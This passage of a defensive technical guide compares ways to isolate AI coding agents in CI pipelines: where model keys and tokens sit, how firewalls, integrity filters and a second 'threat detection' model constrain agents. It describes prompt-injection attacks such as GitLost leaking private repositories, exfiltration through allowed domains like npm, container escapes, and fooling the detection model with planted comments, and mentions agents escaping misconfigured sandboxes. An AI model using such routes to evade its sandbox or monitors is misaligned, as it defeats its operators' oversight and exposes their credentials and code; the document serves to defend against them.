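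GitLab chose the fallback so that work continues when the sandbox is unavailable, but the loss of the sandbox is easy to miss because the review still appears and the job still passes. Ordinary changes can cause it, such as a team building its own image to get a newer compiler, or an administrator forbidding jobs to create namespaces in order to make the runner safer. An attacker then only needs to find a project where the sandbox isn't running, and if the job logs are public, the attacker can see the warning there.

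A newer setting makes GitLab fail the job when the sandbox is unavailable. A group's owner or an administrator can turn it on, and individual projects can't turn it off. But GitLab only checks for a command named `srt`. A project's own image or set-up script can change what that command does, so GitLab warns that the setting can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply either one. GitLab also recommends restricting outbound traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the runner's host. This is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the project's image.

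The Codex action mostly fails closed. If a workflow calls it a second time in the same job, when `sudo` is no longer available, the action stops with an error because it can't apply its protections. GitHub Agentic Workflows also aims to fail closed. GitHub Next's *Security Architecture* (December 2025) names only one case in which the network firewall fails open, when someone with root access to the runner deletes the rules.

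### The whole agent in a container

A container applies namespaces to the whole agent, including its harness. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this by default with Docker. Two other containers on the same runner hold the credentials. One has the model provider's token and forwards the agent's requests, and the other is a gateway with the keys for MCP tools. The agent's container has its own view of processes, so an injected command can't find the programs that hold the keys and read their environment, as GitInject's attack on Gemini did.

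The containers still share the runner's kernel, which both handles the agent's system calls (requests to the kernel, such as to open a file or a network connection) and enforces the boundary around the agent. A flaw in how the kernel handles a system call can give an attacker control of the entire runner. Dropping capabilities reduces the number of requests an attacker can try, and GitHub's set-up process drops its capability to change the firewall rules before the agent starts.

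The agent's container also shares files with the host, because many coding agents fail in a bare container without the project's compilers and tools. GitHub wrote in March 2026 that it mounts the runner's entire file system read-only in the container, then covers selected paths with empty directories. But GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration*, as of April, lists the home directory, the workspace and `/tmp` as writable. It also lists all of the host's environment variables as passing into the container, while according to the May version of GitHub's *Security Architecture*, only some do. This difference matters for credentials because workflow authors usually supply keys as environment variables. A team can check its own workflow by setting a fake secret and printing the environment from inside the container.

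An attacker would probably begin with these shared files and variables. If an earlier step logs in to a package registry and saves the password in the home directory, the agent may be able to read it without exploiting a vulnerability. GitHub hides the socket for sending commands to the Docker daemon, which would otherwise give the agent an easy way to escape its container. If the workflow's author has left no secrets in the shared files or variables, GitHub considers the boundary safe unless there is a vulnerability in its firewall, the tool gateway, the container software, the kernel, the hypervisor or the hardware. This assessment excludes side channels, such as inferring a secret from the timing of another program.

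Augment Code, which sells a coding agent, cites two such vulnerabilities, from 2019 and 2024, in runc, the program that Docker uses to start containers. Both allowed code in a container to take control of the host. Stricter settings, such as using the access-control system SELinux, prevented the attack in some configurations. Code can also escape without any vulnerability if someone gives the container full privileges or control of the Docker daemon.

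This is hard to turn into a probability for CI. The attacks on shared runners described earlier didn't need a container escape because the keys were available without one, so they can't be used to estimate how often an injected agent could escape. GitHub writes that agents have surprisingly many tricks for completing their tasks and expects some to try to break out, but it gives no figures. Hosted runners help because the attacker has only the length of one job and can't return to the same runner later. An outsider would need a flaw that GitHub hadn't yet patched in its current runner image.

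### A kernel in between: gVisor

Containers can be isolated more strongly without a virtual machine. gVisor, an open-source project started by Google, puts an additional kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that reimplements the Linux kernel's functions. When the agent opens a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and handles it, so the request never goes directly to the host's kernel. *gVisor Isolation*, from the Agent Sandbox project for running agents on Kubernetes clusters, explains that someone who exploits a container-escape flaw reaches only gVisor's kernel. They then need another flaw to reach the host.

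gVisor therefore contains most failures that come from the host kernel's handling of unusual requests. It can't contain mistakes in configuration. If someone shares a directory that contains a key, the agent can read the key through gVisor as easily as without it.

Compatibility is the main difficulty with gVisor. According to a gVisor post about Tencent's use of it for training agents, a reimplementation of Linux needs thorough testing when any project might run in it (gVisor, 2026). The firewall in GitHub's design depends on iptables, the Linux system for redirecting network traffic, which gVisor supports only partly, so a team might not be able to put the existing agent container into gVisor unchanged.

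### The agent in a microVM

A microVM gives the agent its own kernel, and the processor enforces the separation. Modern processors run guest systems in a special mode, and the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, decides which physical memory each guest can reach. The guest's kernel handles the agent's system calls, so an attacker who exploits that kernel gains control of only the microVM. To reach credentials on the runner, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in a device it simulates for the guest.

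Docker (2026) describes running the agent in a microVM, which GitHub Agentic Workflows has supported since July 2026. According to the Docker documentation, each sandbox has its own kernel and shares no memory or processes with the host. The agent can have root access and a private Docker daemon inside the microVM, neither of which would be safe to grant in an ordinary container. The credentials stay outside, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests.

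A microVM still has connections to its host, and an attacker can use them without breaking the hypervisor. For example, Docker's sandbox can forward the host's SSH agent, a program that signs login requests with a private key. Programs in the sandbox cannot read the key, but they can request signatures. If the key opens a production server, a prompt-injected agent could log in for as long as the sandbox runs. Forwarding meets the first goal of separation because the key cannot be copied, but it fails the second because the agent can still use the key.

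The shared workspace is a more common weakness. If a prompt-injected agent edits the project's build file and a later step runs `make test` on the runner, outside the microVM, the attacker's commands run where the credentials are held. All three single-runner arrangements have this problem, and a stronger sandbox doesn't solve it. OpenAI advises running Codex as the last step in a job so that no later step inherits unexpected changes.

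Running a microVM on a CI machine depends on nested virtualization, or running one virtual machine inside another. The Tencent post claims that microVMs must run directly on physical machines, but Docker's example ran on a standard Ubuntu runner hosted by GitHub. GitHub's documentation says nested virtualization on these runners is technically possible but experimental, with no guarantee of stability or performance. As of November 2026, GitHub also offers previews of two other kinds of microVM for Agentic Workflows, Cloud Hypervisor and NVX, on compatible machines.

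### Does a container suffice when the runner is disposable?

An agent that escapes its container on a hosted runner is usually still inside a temporary virtual machine, so it's reasonable to ask what a second virtual machine would add.

Mossaka (2026), in *docs*, a February design note for the Agentic Workflows firewall, argues that a microVM would add little. The runner already has its own kernel and file system, and the outer virtual machine separates it from other customers' machines. The firewall is meant to control where the agent can connect, and a container is enough for that. Mossaka also objects that microVMs start more slowly, are more complex to operate and need a virtualization feature that hosted runners didn't provide.

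GitHub itself made the opposing argument two weeks later in a post about its security architecture. The outer virtual machine doesn't protect the keys, because they are inside it with the agent. Agentic Workflows moves them into separate containers, but those containers use the same kernel. An attacker who escapes from the agent's container and becomes root on the runner can read the keys.

Mossaka's note is about filtering traffic and GitHub's post is about theft, so both can be right. Even for traffic, the outer virtual machine helps less than Mossaka suggests, because the firewall's rules are also on the runner, and an escaped agent with root access could delete them. This is the only failure that GitHub Next concedes.

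Whether a container is enough depends on what an attacker would gain by escaping it. A container is probably enough for a public project whose agent runs on a hosted runner with a read-only token and a model key that has a low spending limit, because few attackers would use a new kernel exploit to get credentials worth so little. A microVM is the better choice if the runner holds cloud credentials or a package-publishing token, or if it is a permanent machine inside a company's network. Such a machine may not use a disposable virtual machine at all, and an escaped agent could attack other systems. A microVM is also better for an agent that needs root access or its own Docker daemon. Mossaka's objection about availability became much weaker by August, when Docker's example ran on a hosted runner, although GitHub still doesn't officially support that use.

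### A separate job or a remote machine

Teams can keep valuable credentials off the agent's machine. On GitHub's hosted service, a workflow can give the agent's job a read-only token and give the write token to a later job on a separate runner. GitHub Agentic Workflows and OpenAI's current example for Codex both do this. An attacker who takes over the agent's entire runner, including its kernel, still doesn't have the write token.

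The later job has to accept output from the agent, such as review text or code changes. An attacker can try to misuse that job through this output or through anything else both jobs use, such as the package cache that Cline's issue-sorting agent shared with its release workflow.

Separate jobs also provide less protection on self-hosted runners, which a team operates itself, because two jobs may run one after the other on the same machine. OpenAI warns that the Codex action's changes to user accounts and services can outlast the job on a reused runner. An attacker's background process or altered program can persist in the same way, so the team has to discard the machine after each job for this placement to work.

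The model key is harder to move off the agent's runner than the write token, because the harness needs the model's replies throughout the run. In the Codex action and the default set-up of Agentic Workflows, a proxy on that runner holds the key. These systems therefore place the two credentials differently, and an escape from the sandbox could still expose the model key.

A team can keep every long-lived key off the agent's machine by running the agent on a remote service. *It's safe to close your laptop now* describes one such service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AgentCore runs each session in its own Linux microVM, and a gateway connects the agent to services such as GitHub, Jira and Slack while keeping the real tokens outside the agent. To steal a token, an attacker would have to break Amazon's separation between the microVM and the gateway, or find a flaw in the gateway.

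The attacker could still use the gateway as intended. The service lets an agent act as the user who started it, so an injected agent may have a maintainer's broad permissions. Unlike a hosted CI runner's workspace, this one persists between sessions, so anything an attacker leaves there may influence the next run. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* warns about this risk in long-lived workspaces. The CI job also needs a credential to start the remote agent, although that credential can be narrow.

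### Only the tool calls in the sandbox

The last placement puts the boundary inside the agent. The harness runs in a trusted place with the model key, sends each command to a sandbox, and gets the result back. Nothing in the sandbox has to contact the model, so the sandbox needs neither the key nor a model proxy. If the whole agent runs in a sandbox instead, any command that an attacker gets to run there may also be able to use the model proxy.

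OpenClaw (2026), the open-source agent that Cline's attacker installed on users' machines, can run its tools on a remote machine over SSH. It copies the workspace there once, then treats the remote copy as the real one. Later local changes don't appear in the sandbox until someone recreates it. OpenClaw can't run its browser in this kind of sandbox, so a team using it has to check where the browser runs. Solace's *Sandbox Pod Runtimes* describes a product that runs individual tools in their own runtime and can also put the surrounding group of containers under gVisor. Neither product is a CI system, so there is little evidence about how this placement performs in a pipeline.

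Running the tools in a sandbox and leaving the harness outside can be a weak or a strong design. Its strength depends on whether the sandbox is, for example, a restricted process or a microVM in another data center, and on whether every tool runs there. The Claude Code Action that Microsoft tested was a local version of this design, and it exposed the key through a single tool that ran on the harness's side.

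The harness is also exposed because it reads the attacker's material outside the sandbox. If it loads custom tools or commands from a stranger's branch and runs them there, the stranger's code runs next to the model key. OpenAI tells users of the Codex action to treat its configuration file as trusted and never to take it from an untrusted checkout. The same mistake does less damage when the whole agent is in the sandbox, because the stranger's code gets only what the sandbox contains.

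The first four placements in the table below go from weakest to strongest, provided the author hasn't left a credential where the agent can read it.

| Placement and example | Where the credentials are | What the agent shares with them | What an attacker must break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted process on the runner (Codex action, model key) | a process that root owns, on the same runner | kernel, user-readable files, workspace | the kernel or a privileged program |
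| Container on the runner (GitHub Agentic Workflows by default) | neighboring containers | kernel, selected host files, workspace | the container software, the kernel or a trusted container; with gVisor, its kernel first |
| MicroVM on the runner (Docker Sandboxes) | the runner, outside the microVM | workspace, any forwarded services | the hypervisor or a simulated device |
| Separate job or remote machine (write token in Codex's example; AgentCore) | another job's runner or a remote gateway | results passed on, any common cache | the receiving job or gateway, or the provider's isolation between machines |
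| Harness outside, tool calls in a sandbox (OpenClaw) | the harness or its host | commands and results | the tools' sandbox, the harness, or any tool that runs outside the sandbox |

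## How can the agent call a model and use the network without holding any keys?

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent reaches its model and tools through neighboring containers that hold the keys. GitHub announced the system's general release on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*), but much of its documentation on credentials and networking is older. The table follows GitHub's March account and its more detailed one from May.

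| Component | Credentials it holds | What it logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's container, with the harness and its commands | none, by design | sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables |
| Credential proxy for model calls | the model provider's key | metadata about model requests and replies |
| MCP gateway | keys for MCP tools | tool calls and any content it withholds |
| GitHub tool server, in a container that the gateway starts | a GitHub token | tool calls |
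| Squid, a web proxy that filters by domain | none | the destinations that programs try to reach |

GitHub's name for the agent's container, Squid and the network rules around them is the Agent Workflow Firewall.

### Forcing traffic through the filter

Squid can block a forbidden destination only if the agent's traffic goes through it. Programs normally get a web proxy's address from an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, but an attacker's script can ignore it and try to connect directly. The network therefore has to block direct connections.

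GitHub first used packet-redirection rules to send web traffic to the Squid proxy, whatever address a program tried to reach. In December 2025, GitHub described iptables rules on the runner, further rules inside the agent's container that rewrote packets' destinations, and Squid's own list of domains. The May 2026 documentation still describes this kind of redirection. It works for programs without proxy support, but installing rules on the runner requires root.

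By 24 October 2026, the default had changed. According to GitHub's *Self-Hosted Runners*, the agent's container now connects to an internal Docker network that has no route to the internet. Squid's container connects to both this network and one with internet access, so the agent can reach the internet only through Squid. A script that ignores the proxy settings and tries to contact an internet server directly can't reach it. GitHub keeps iptables rules inside the containers as a second layer.

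The newer design fails more safely, because losing a redirection rule no longer opens a path to the internet. The firewall also no longer needs `sudo` on the runner, which helps companies that forbid privileged CI jobs. The design still depends on Docker, and on a Kubernetes cluster the container that runs Docker needs full privileges, even though the one that runs the job doesn't. An attacker who controls Docker can presumably attach the agent to another network.

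In 2026, AI agents got out of several test environments that their operators had misconfigured, so it's worth checking from inside the sandbox that a direct connection fails.

### A call to the model

Suppose the agent is reviewing the stranger's pull request and the harness needs the model's next reply. With the credential proxy, the call works like this:

1. Before the agent starts, the workflow gives the provider's key to the credential proxy. The agent's container gets only the proxy's address, in the variable that normally tells a harness where to find the model.
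2. The harness sends its prompt to that address without a real key.
3. The proxy adds the key to the request's headers and sends the request to Squid.
4. Squid checks that the provider's domain is on the allowlist and opens a connection. It logs the domain, but it normally can't read the key or the prompt because the proxy and the provider encrypt the traffic between them.
5. The provider checks the key and replies. The proxy logs metadata about the exchange and returns the reply to the harness.

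*API Proxy Sidecar*, from the firewall's documentation, describes this route for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Harnesses let users set the model's address, so their code doesn't need to change.

GitHub has reduced what an attacker would gain by escaping the agent's container and finding the key. In June 2026, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could use the job's temporary `GITHUB_TOKEN` for GitHub Copilot instead of a long-lived personal token. For other models, GitHub documents short-lived credentials that a workflow gets by proving its identity to Google or Microsoft's Azure, and GitHub has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. A project that uses any of these options doesn't have to store a permanent model key.

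The proxy prevents theft of the key better than it prevents misuse. GitHub warned in May that the proxy isn't a separate authentication boundary for code already running in the agent's container. If a prompt injection gets the agent to run a script, the script can send its own prompts to the proxy, which will add the key. These prompts bypass the harness, so its system prompt and tool restrictions don't apply.

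A password for the proxy wouldn't help much, because the harness would need it, so the password would be in the same container as the attacker's script. The proxy could limit the number of requests or the choice of models, but a script could still use up whatever the limits allow.

This is still much less harmful than a stolen key, because access to the proxy ends with the job. According to GitHub, the default time limit for an agent's job was 20 minutes in April. The remaining risk is therefore mostly a larger bill, similar to the billing attack in GitInject.

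### Which environment variables reach the agent?

GitHub wrote in March that it wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets". Its April documentation appears to contradict this by describing an option, `--env-all`, that passes all environment variables to the sandbox. The May documentation mentions only some variables, with `USER` and `PATH` as examples.

The March goal and the April option probably apply to different variables. GitHub's system manages the model key and the keys for MCP tools itself, and its configuration determines which container gets each one. According to the firewall's documentation, the model keys are never exposed to the agent's container when the credential proxy is on. `--env-all` passes the other variables through so that compilers and other tools set up by earlier steps keep working.

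The option leaves out some variables, mainly to avoid conflicts. It skips the shell's bookkeeping variables, such as `PWD`, and the runner's proxy settings, which the firewall replaces with its own. It handles `PATH` separately. Under the April description, a secret that the workflow's author has added, such as a database password for the tests, still reaches the agent. The May wording may mean that GitHub has since narrowed the rule, but it doesn't fully list what gets through. Workflow authors should assume that the agent can read any secret they set as an environment variable for its job.

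At least one version of the firewall also seems to have passed a GitHub token to the agent's container, with a safeguard meant to let programs read it only once. So "zero secrets" is better read as a design goal than as a guarantee for every release and configuration.

A workflow author can also deliberately bypass the separation. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows that grant direct write permissions.

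Before the job uploads its logs and other output, a final step searches them for the workflow's secrets and replaces each match with its first three characters followed by asterisks. This catches accidental leaks, but it looks for exact values, so it would miss a key that the agent had altered first, as in Microsoft's attack on Claude Code Action.

### Reading an issue

The agent may also need to read the issue that a pull request claims to fix. In the May 2026 design, the request takes this route:

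1. The model calls a tool named `issue_read`, and the harness addresses the call to the MCP gateway. The gateway is outside the agent's network, so the call goes through Squid, which lets it pass only if the gateway's address is on the allowlist.
2. The gateway logs the call and passes it to the GitHub tool server. The workflow's configuration lists the operations that this server offers, so a read-only agent can't call one such as `delete_repository`.
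3. The tool server uses its GitHub token to request the issue from GitHub.
4. The gateway checks who wrote the returned content and removes anything below the workflow's trust threshold. It records each removal in a file named `gateway.jsonl`.
5. The harness receives the remaining text and gives it to the model.

The agent never sees the GitHub token. It may have a key for the gateway, since GitHub's April example sets one, but an outsider couldn't use that key without access to the runner. If the agent tries to post a comment, the gateway's tools only record the proposed comment, and a later job handles it.

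The gateway is an attractive target because it can run Docker commands, which it does to start the tool servers. It also handles requests from the agent and text from strangers. An attacker who found a serious flaw in it could probably take over the runner.

By 30 May, GitHub was recommending its command-line program, `gh`, instead of the tool server for most reads. According to GitHub's *Glossary*, `gh` is already authenticated when the agent uses it and performs better than the tool server. The October documentation lists an additional proxy container for this mode, so the token is presumably there. Workflows that need the tool server's other functions can still use it.

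### Filtering text by author

In step 4, the gateway applies what GitHub calls integrity filtering. It filters content by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it, regardless of wording, so an attacker can't get past it by rephrasing an instruction, as they might with a model that refuses suspicious text. The workflow's author chooses one of four minimum levels, listed here as GitHub described them in May 2026.

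| Minimum level | What the agent can read |
| --- | --- |
| `merged` | merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| `approved` | also content from owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots |
| `unapproved` | also content from other contributors, including first-time contributors to the project |
| `none` | everything except content from blocked users |

Public repositories use the `approved` filter by default, and private repositories have no filter by default. Maintainers can also let a single issue through by adding an approval label, which is convenient for issues from strangers. But the label applies to the whole issue, not to one version of its text. If the filter doesn't check for later edits, an attacker could add the injection after a maintainer has applied the label.

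The default strongly protects an agent that only needs to read maintainers' text. It's much less useful for an agent that sorts new issues, because strangers write many of them. GitHub suggests `unapproved` or `none` for such workflows, but either setting removes much of the protection.

The filter also covers only what the agent reads through GitHub's tools, and an attacker's text can arrive in other ways:

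- **Files on disk.** The gateway doesn't see a `CLAUDE.md` that a workflow copies from a pull request. This was the most successful route in GitInject. GitHub's compiler, which turns the author's description into a workflow, blocks one dangerous case. In strict mode, it rejects a workflow that uses `pull_request_target` unless the author turns off the automatic checkout.
- **Text in the prompt.** A workflow can put the text of the triggering issue directly into the prompt. A separate program cleans this text first. For example, it makes hidden HTML comments visible as ordinary text and removes links to unapproved domains. An instruction in plain English survives the cleaning.
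- **Other tools.** Forkast describes an attack called Agentjacking, in which researchers at Tenet Threat Labs hijacked coding agents through error messages from Sentry, an error-tracking service. In GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, each new source of data needs its own component to label the content, and support for sources other than GitHub was still to come.

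### A private repository in a public comment

The security company Noma demonstrated an attack on Agentic Workflows that required no stolen key. Levi reports in *GitLost* that Noma's researchers posted an issue in an organization's public repository and got the agent to reveal the contents of a private one. MCP Directory's *GitLost* dates the disclosure to 6 July 2026.

The workflow in the test started when someone assigned an issue. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the agent read the issue's title and body, and it could read the organization's other repositories and post a comment. The issue contained instructions to fetch private text, which the agent did with a valid token before including the text in its public reply.

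Levi describes the attacker as unauthenticated, which overstates how easy the attack is. Anyone posting an issue needs a GitHub account, and outsiders normally can't assign issues in someone else's repository, so the attacker had to wait for a maintainer or an automatic rule to assign the issue. But the attacker didn't need to belong to the organization, and a maintainer might well assign an issue that looks ordinary.

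The attack also depends on a token with unusually wide access. GitHub's documentation lists a separate personal or app token for work across repositories, so the organization must have supplied one. If a workflow omits the `allowed-repos` setting, the agent can read every repository that the token can. The setting can limit the agent to the workflow's own repository (`current`) or to public repositories (`public`). For a workflow that answers strangers, it's safer still to use a token that can't read private repositories, because then a mistake in the filter's settings can't expose them.

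Integrity filtering might have stopped the attack by hiding the stranger's issue from the agent. It wouldn't have helped if the workflow had put the issue's text directly into the prompt, or if the workflow's author had lowered the threshold so that the agent could answer outsiders.

Code could block the leak covered in The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* even when the model obeys the attacker, and GitHub Next describes a way to do it. The article reports the researchers' view that no code change can fix the flaw, which is reasonable if the flaw is that the model can't reliably tell instructions from data.

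The method is called decentralized information flow control. Every piece of data has a set of secrecy tags that record where it came from. To read from a private repository, the agent must have that repository's tag. It may then write only to places that have all of the agent's tags. A public comment has no such tag, so the system would refuse to post it, whatever it contained. This would also block harmless comments, so an agent with access to private code could not answer a stranger's question in public unless somebody approved an exception.

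When GitHub Next published its article, GitHub's system tracked secrecy tags but didn't yet enforce them. GitHub Next therefore acknowledged that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories.

GitHub seems to have treated GitLost as a configuration problem. Forkast reports that GitHub updated its documentation but published no security advisory or entry in the CVE catalog of known vulnerabilities. The Next Web wrote in July that GitHub hadn't yet documented the problem, so the update may have come later. GitHub's position is defensible because the problem arises only if someone adds the wider token, but a narrower default for `allowed-repos` would make that mistake less harmful.

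### Downloading a package

Suppose the agent now has to install a JavaScript package before it can run the project's tests. It runs `npm install`, and npm sends Squid a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`. Public packages don't require a credential, so no component adds one. Squid opens the connection if the workflow's allowlist includes `node`, GitHub's bundle of domains for JavaScript tools.

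If the bundle is missing, Squid blocks the request. According to GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide*, the report that GitHub's tool produces from the firewall log then lists the blocked domain and includes a suggestion to add `node`. Authors can also block all outside destinations without cutting the agent off from its model.

npm and the registry encrypt their traffic, so Squid can read the domain, the time and the amount of data, but not the full URL, the headers or the content. It can't distinguish a package download from an upload. When the author allows a domain, they therefore allow everything that the domain's owner lets people do there.

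An attacker can use this to get data out. The injected text could include the attacker's own npm token and tell the agent to publish a package containing the project's source code. The request would go to an approved domain, and the agent wouldn't need any of the project's keys. The same attack works with any allowed service where people can store data, including GitHub.

If the project is private, the author should keep the allowlist short, because the code may be the most valuable thing in the sandbox. A public project's source code is already public, so there may be little left to steal once the keys are outside the sandbox.

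An npm package can include scripts that run during installation. In the sandbox, these scripts have the same access as the agent, so a malicious package could use the credential proxy without any prompt injection.

### Decrypting the traffic

The firewall can inspect encrypted traffic if the author turns on the `ssl-bump` option. Squid then poses as the website by presenting its own certificate to the agent's programs. It decrypts each request, checks it, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. GitHub's *Network Permissions* shows how an author can use this to allow only some addresses on a domain, such as `https://github.com/githubnext/*`.

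This prevents some leaks. If an author allows downloads from only one GitHub organization, the agent can't send data to an attacker's repository outside it. But the patterns in GitHub's example cover only the address. npm uses the same address to fetch a package's details and to publish a new version, so a pattern that allows fetching would also allow publishing.

Decryption also makes Squid a more valuable target. Squid otherwise holds no credentials, but once it decrypts traffic it can read everything that programs send through it, including passwords. The programs in the sandbox must also trust Squid's certificate, and any that accept only certificates they already know will stop working. Each request also takes some extra processing. For a public project, these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefit. Decryption is easier to justify for a private project that has to allow a large shared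 domain such as `github.com`.

Private packages are harder because the registry requires a token. The credential proxy only serves model calls, and `npm install` doesn't go through the MCP gateway. An author can install the packages before the agent starts and then delete the token, but the agent can't add another private package later. If the author leaves the token in the sandbox, an attacker may be able to steal it.

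Docker's sandboxes have a more general solution. According to Docker's *Credentials*, an author can store a custom secret for a particular domain. The sandbox gets a placeholder, which Docker's proxy replaces with the real value in traffic to that domain. A program can then log in to a private service without having the secret, although an injected command could do the same. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy has to decrypt each request to find the placeholder.

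## How does the agent's work reach the repository if the agent cannot write to it?

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent records its requested change in a file, and a later job with write permission checks the request and carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the rules for these requests, which GitHub calls "safe outputs". The specification is a working draft dated 1 October. It describes what the software must do, so a particular release may not meet all of its requirements.

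### A bug fix, from request to pull request

Suppose a user reports in an issue that a program crashes when a date is empty, and a maintainer starts an agent to fix the crash.

1. The agent reads the issue, edits the date parser, adds a test and commits both to its local copy of the repository. It needs no write permission on GitHub for this, because the commit stays on the runner.
2. The agent calls a tool named `create_pull_request` with a title and a description. A tool server in a separate container checks that the request has the right fields and appends it to a file. The server reports success to the agent, although nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
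3. The workflow exports the commits as a patch, a text file of changed lines. It uploads the patch and the request as artifacts, which are files that GitHub stores for later jobs.
4. A detection job downloads the artifacts and has a second model look for malicious content.
5. If the second model finds no threat, a job with write permission runs further checks, applies the patch to a new branch and opens a draft pull request.

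The project's code may have changed since the agent started working. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that the last job first tries to combine the patch with the newest code. If the two conflict, the job starts the branch from the older commit that the agent worked on, and a person resolves the conflict.

| Job | GitHub permissions in this example | Material it handles |
| --- | --- | --- |
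| Agent | read access to code and issues | the issue, the code and anything an attacker wrote in them |
| Threat detection | no write access | the artifacts |
| Pull request creation | write access to contents, pull requests and, by default, issues | the artifacts and a fresh copy of the repository |

If an organization forbids Actions from creating pull requests, the last job instead opens an issue with a link to the branch. The job needs write access to issues only for this fallback, so an author who turns it off can drop the permission.

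The remaining write permissions are broader than the task requires. `contents: write` also allows pushes to existing branches, and together with the pull request permission it is enough to merge a change. So only the last job's code and any branch protection the project has set up keep the agent's patch on a new branch.

The specification describes the tool server as holding a GitHub token and running Git in a folder that the agent can write to, which is hard to reconcile with the separation of permissions. Git reads settings from such a folder, and some settings name programs for Git to run, so an attacker could plant a setting that runs a command where the token is held. GitHub's main defence is to have the server look for repositories using only a Git command that reads one setting and starts no other program. It's unclear what the token permits, because the specification forbids write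 credentials in the agent's job but also mentions this server pushing commits.

### Checks that follow fixed rules

Most of the checks are deterministic, so the same request always gets the same result. An attacker can look for a gap in them but can't get an exception through persuasion.

| What the rule covers | Default for a pull request |
| --- | --- |
| Type of operation | only the types that the workflow's author lists |
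| Number | one per run |
| Size of the patch | at most 100 files and 1,024 KB |
| Destination | a branch fixed in the configuration |
| Allowed files | no restriction until the author lists some |
| Protected files | dependency lists, agent instruction files, `.github/`, other top-level hidden folders, common documents such as `README.md` |
| Links in text | web and email links only; no filter by domain until the author lists domains |

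The agent's request must pass several of these rules in a fixed order, and failing any of them prevents the call to GitHub. The agent's job checks the request's fields, but an attacker who had taken over the runner could bypass this check by writing to the file directly. The later job therefore has to validate the request again, and it ignores any field that the configuration doesn't declare.

If the agent makes more requests of one type than the limit allows, the job rejects all of them. For example, if the agent may open three pull requests and asks for four, it gets none. GitHub chose this to avoid half-finished work, but it means losing three fixes that may have been good.

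The list of operation types matters most, because it determines the worst thing a hijacked agent can request. According to GitHub's *Example*, a page about automated repository maintenance, an operation that the workflow's author hasn't listed never reaches GitHub's API. But the specification also has types named `merge_pull_request` and `approve_workflow_run`, which don't belong in a workflow that reads text from strangers. The first lets the agent request the merge of its own change, and the second could let CI run without a person's approval.

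The job also cleans titles, descriptions and comments. It deletes invisible characters and hidden comments, disables commands such as `/close`, and neutralizes mentions of people outside an approved list. These rules don't apply to the code in a patch, and applying them would break it. They would probably have missed the invisible image tag in Microsoft's documentation case, because the bot put it in a file.

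GitHub removes secrets by masking known ones and searching for strings that look like credentials. The specification rates this search as only moderately effective because it misses new formats. The search also can't recognize private source code as secret, so a permitted comment like the one in GitLost could still leak that code.

The October specification adds a default restriction on moving data from private workflows to public places, and strict mode rejects any attempt to turn it off. GitLost began with a workflow in a public repository, so it isn't clear that this restriction would have stopped it.

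### Protected files

The protected-file rule compares the paths in a patch with a list. An author can also set `allowed-files`, a second list that every changed file must match. To let an agent edit a protected file, the author must then allow it under both rules. An `allowed-files` list suits an agent that only writes release notes, but an agent that fixes bugs may need to edit almost any source file.

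GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about what happens by default when a patch touches a protected file. According to the pull-request page, the job refuses the patch. The June 2026 version of GitHub's *Threat Detection* also describes a refusal in one place, but a table on the same page lists the default as opening the pull request with a review that requests changes.

The shorter and fuller versions of GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* also differ on the `fallback-to-issue` setting, which leaves the decision to a person. In the shorter version, the job pushes the branch and then opens an issue, but in the fuller version it doesn't push. The difference matters because a push can start other workflows. Workflow authors should set the policy explicitly and test it with a harmless change to a protected file.

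### What a second model adds

Fixed rules can't establish whether a patch does only what it is supposed to do. A change to the date parser might also remove a login check, and it would pass every rule in the table if the file isn't protected. The detection job is meant to catch this kind of change.

GitHub's detection job gives a second model the original prompt, the agent's requests and the patch. The model answers three yes-or-no questions, about prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, and lists its reasons. In the April 2026 version of GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a "yes" to any question or a failure of the detection job stops all writes. By June, GitHub had added a milder warning, which lets the pull request through with a review requesting changes. That review blocks a merge only if the project's branch rules require reviews.

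The second model has some advantages over the first. Its only task is to look for threats, and it has no write access, so an attacker who hijacks it gains only a false "safe" verdict. It also works from the artifacts rather than a copy of the repository, which should keep its harness from loading a malicious `CLAUDE.md` as trusted instructions.

But the attacker can still influence what the second model reads. An attacker who has taken over the first agent through an injection can have it write text for the second model, such as a code comment claiming that the security team requested the change. In GitHub's diagram of the process, text cleaning comes after detection, so the second model may read hidden text that a maintainer would never see. By default it also runs on the same AI engine as the first agent, so an argument that worked on one may well work on the other. A workflow author can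 choose a different engine, which probably makes the two less likely to make the same mistakes.

Seeing only the patch also limits the second model, because whether a changed line is dangerous often depends on code elsewhere that calls it.

GitHub's documentation of the job doesn't give detection or false-alarm rates, so it's hard to say how much the second model contributes. False alarms could matter as much as misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one proposal in 1,000 is malicious, and that the model catches 90% of malicious proposals and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It would raise about 20 false alarms for each malicious proposal, and fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real. A team in that position might turn the job off, which takes one line of configuration. A team could estimate both rates for itself by running the job on past pull requests, some with flaws added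 on purpose.

Authors can also add conventional scanners, such as Semgrep for risky code patterns and TruffleHog for credentials. These don't follow instructions in the text they scan, but they find only what their rules describe. Another of GitHub's examples adds Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe". The script mistakenly passes any answer containing "safe", including "unsafe", so it would approve what it should block. GitHub points to a fuller version in its repository, which may not have this problem.

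I would treat the second model as a useful extra filter and design the rest of the workflow as if it didn't exist.

### How a proposed change can reach the credentials

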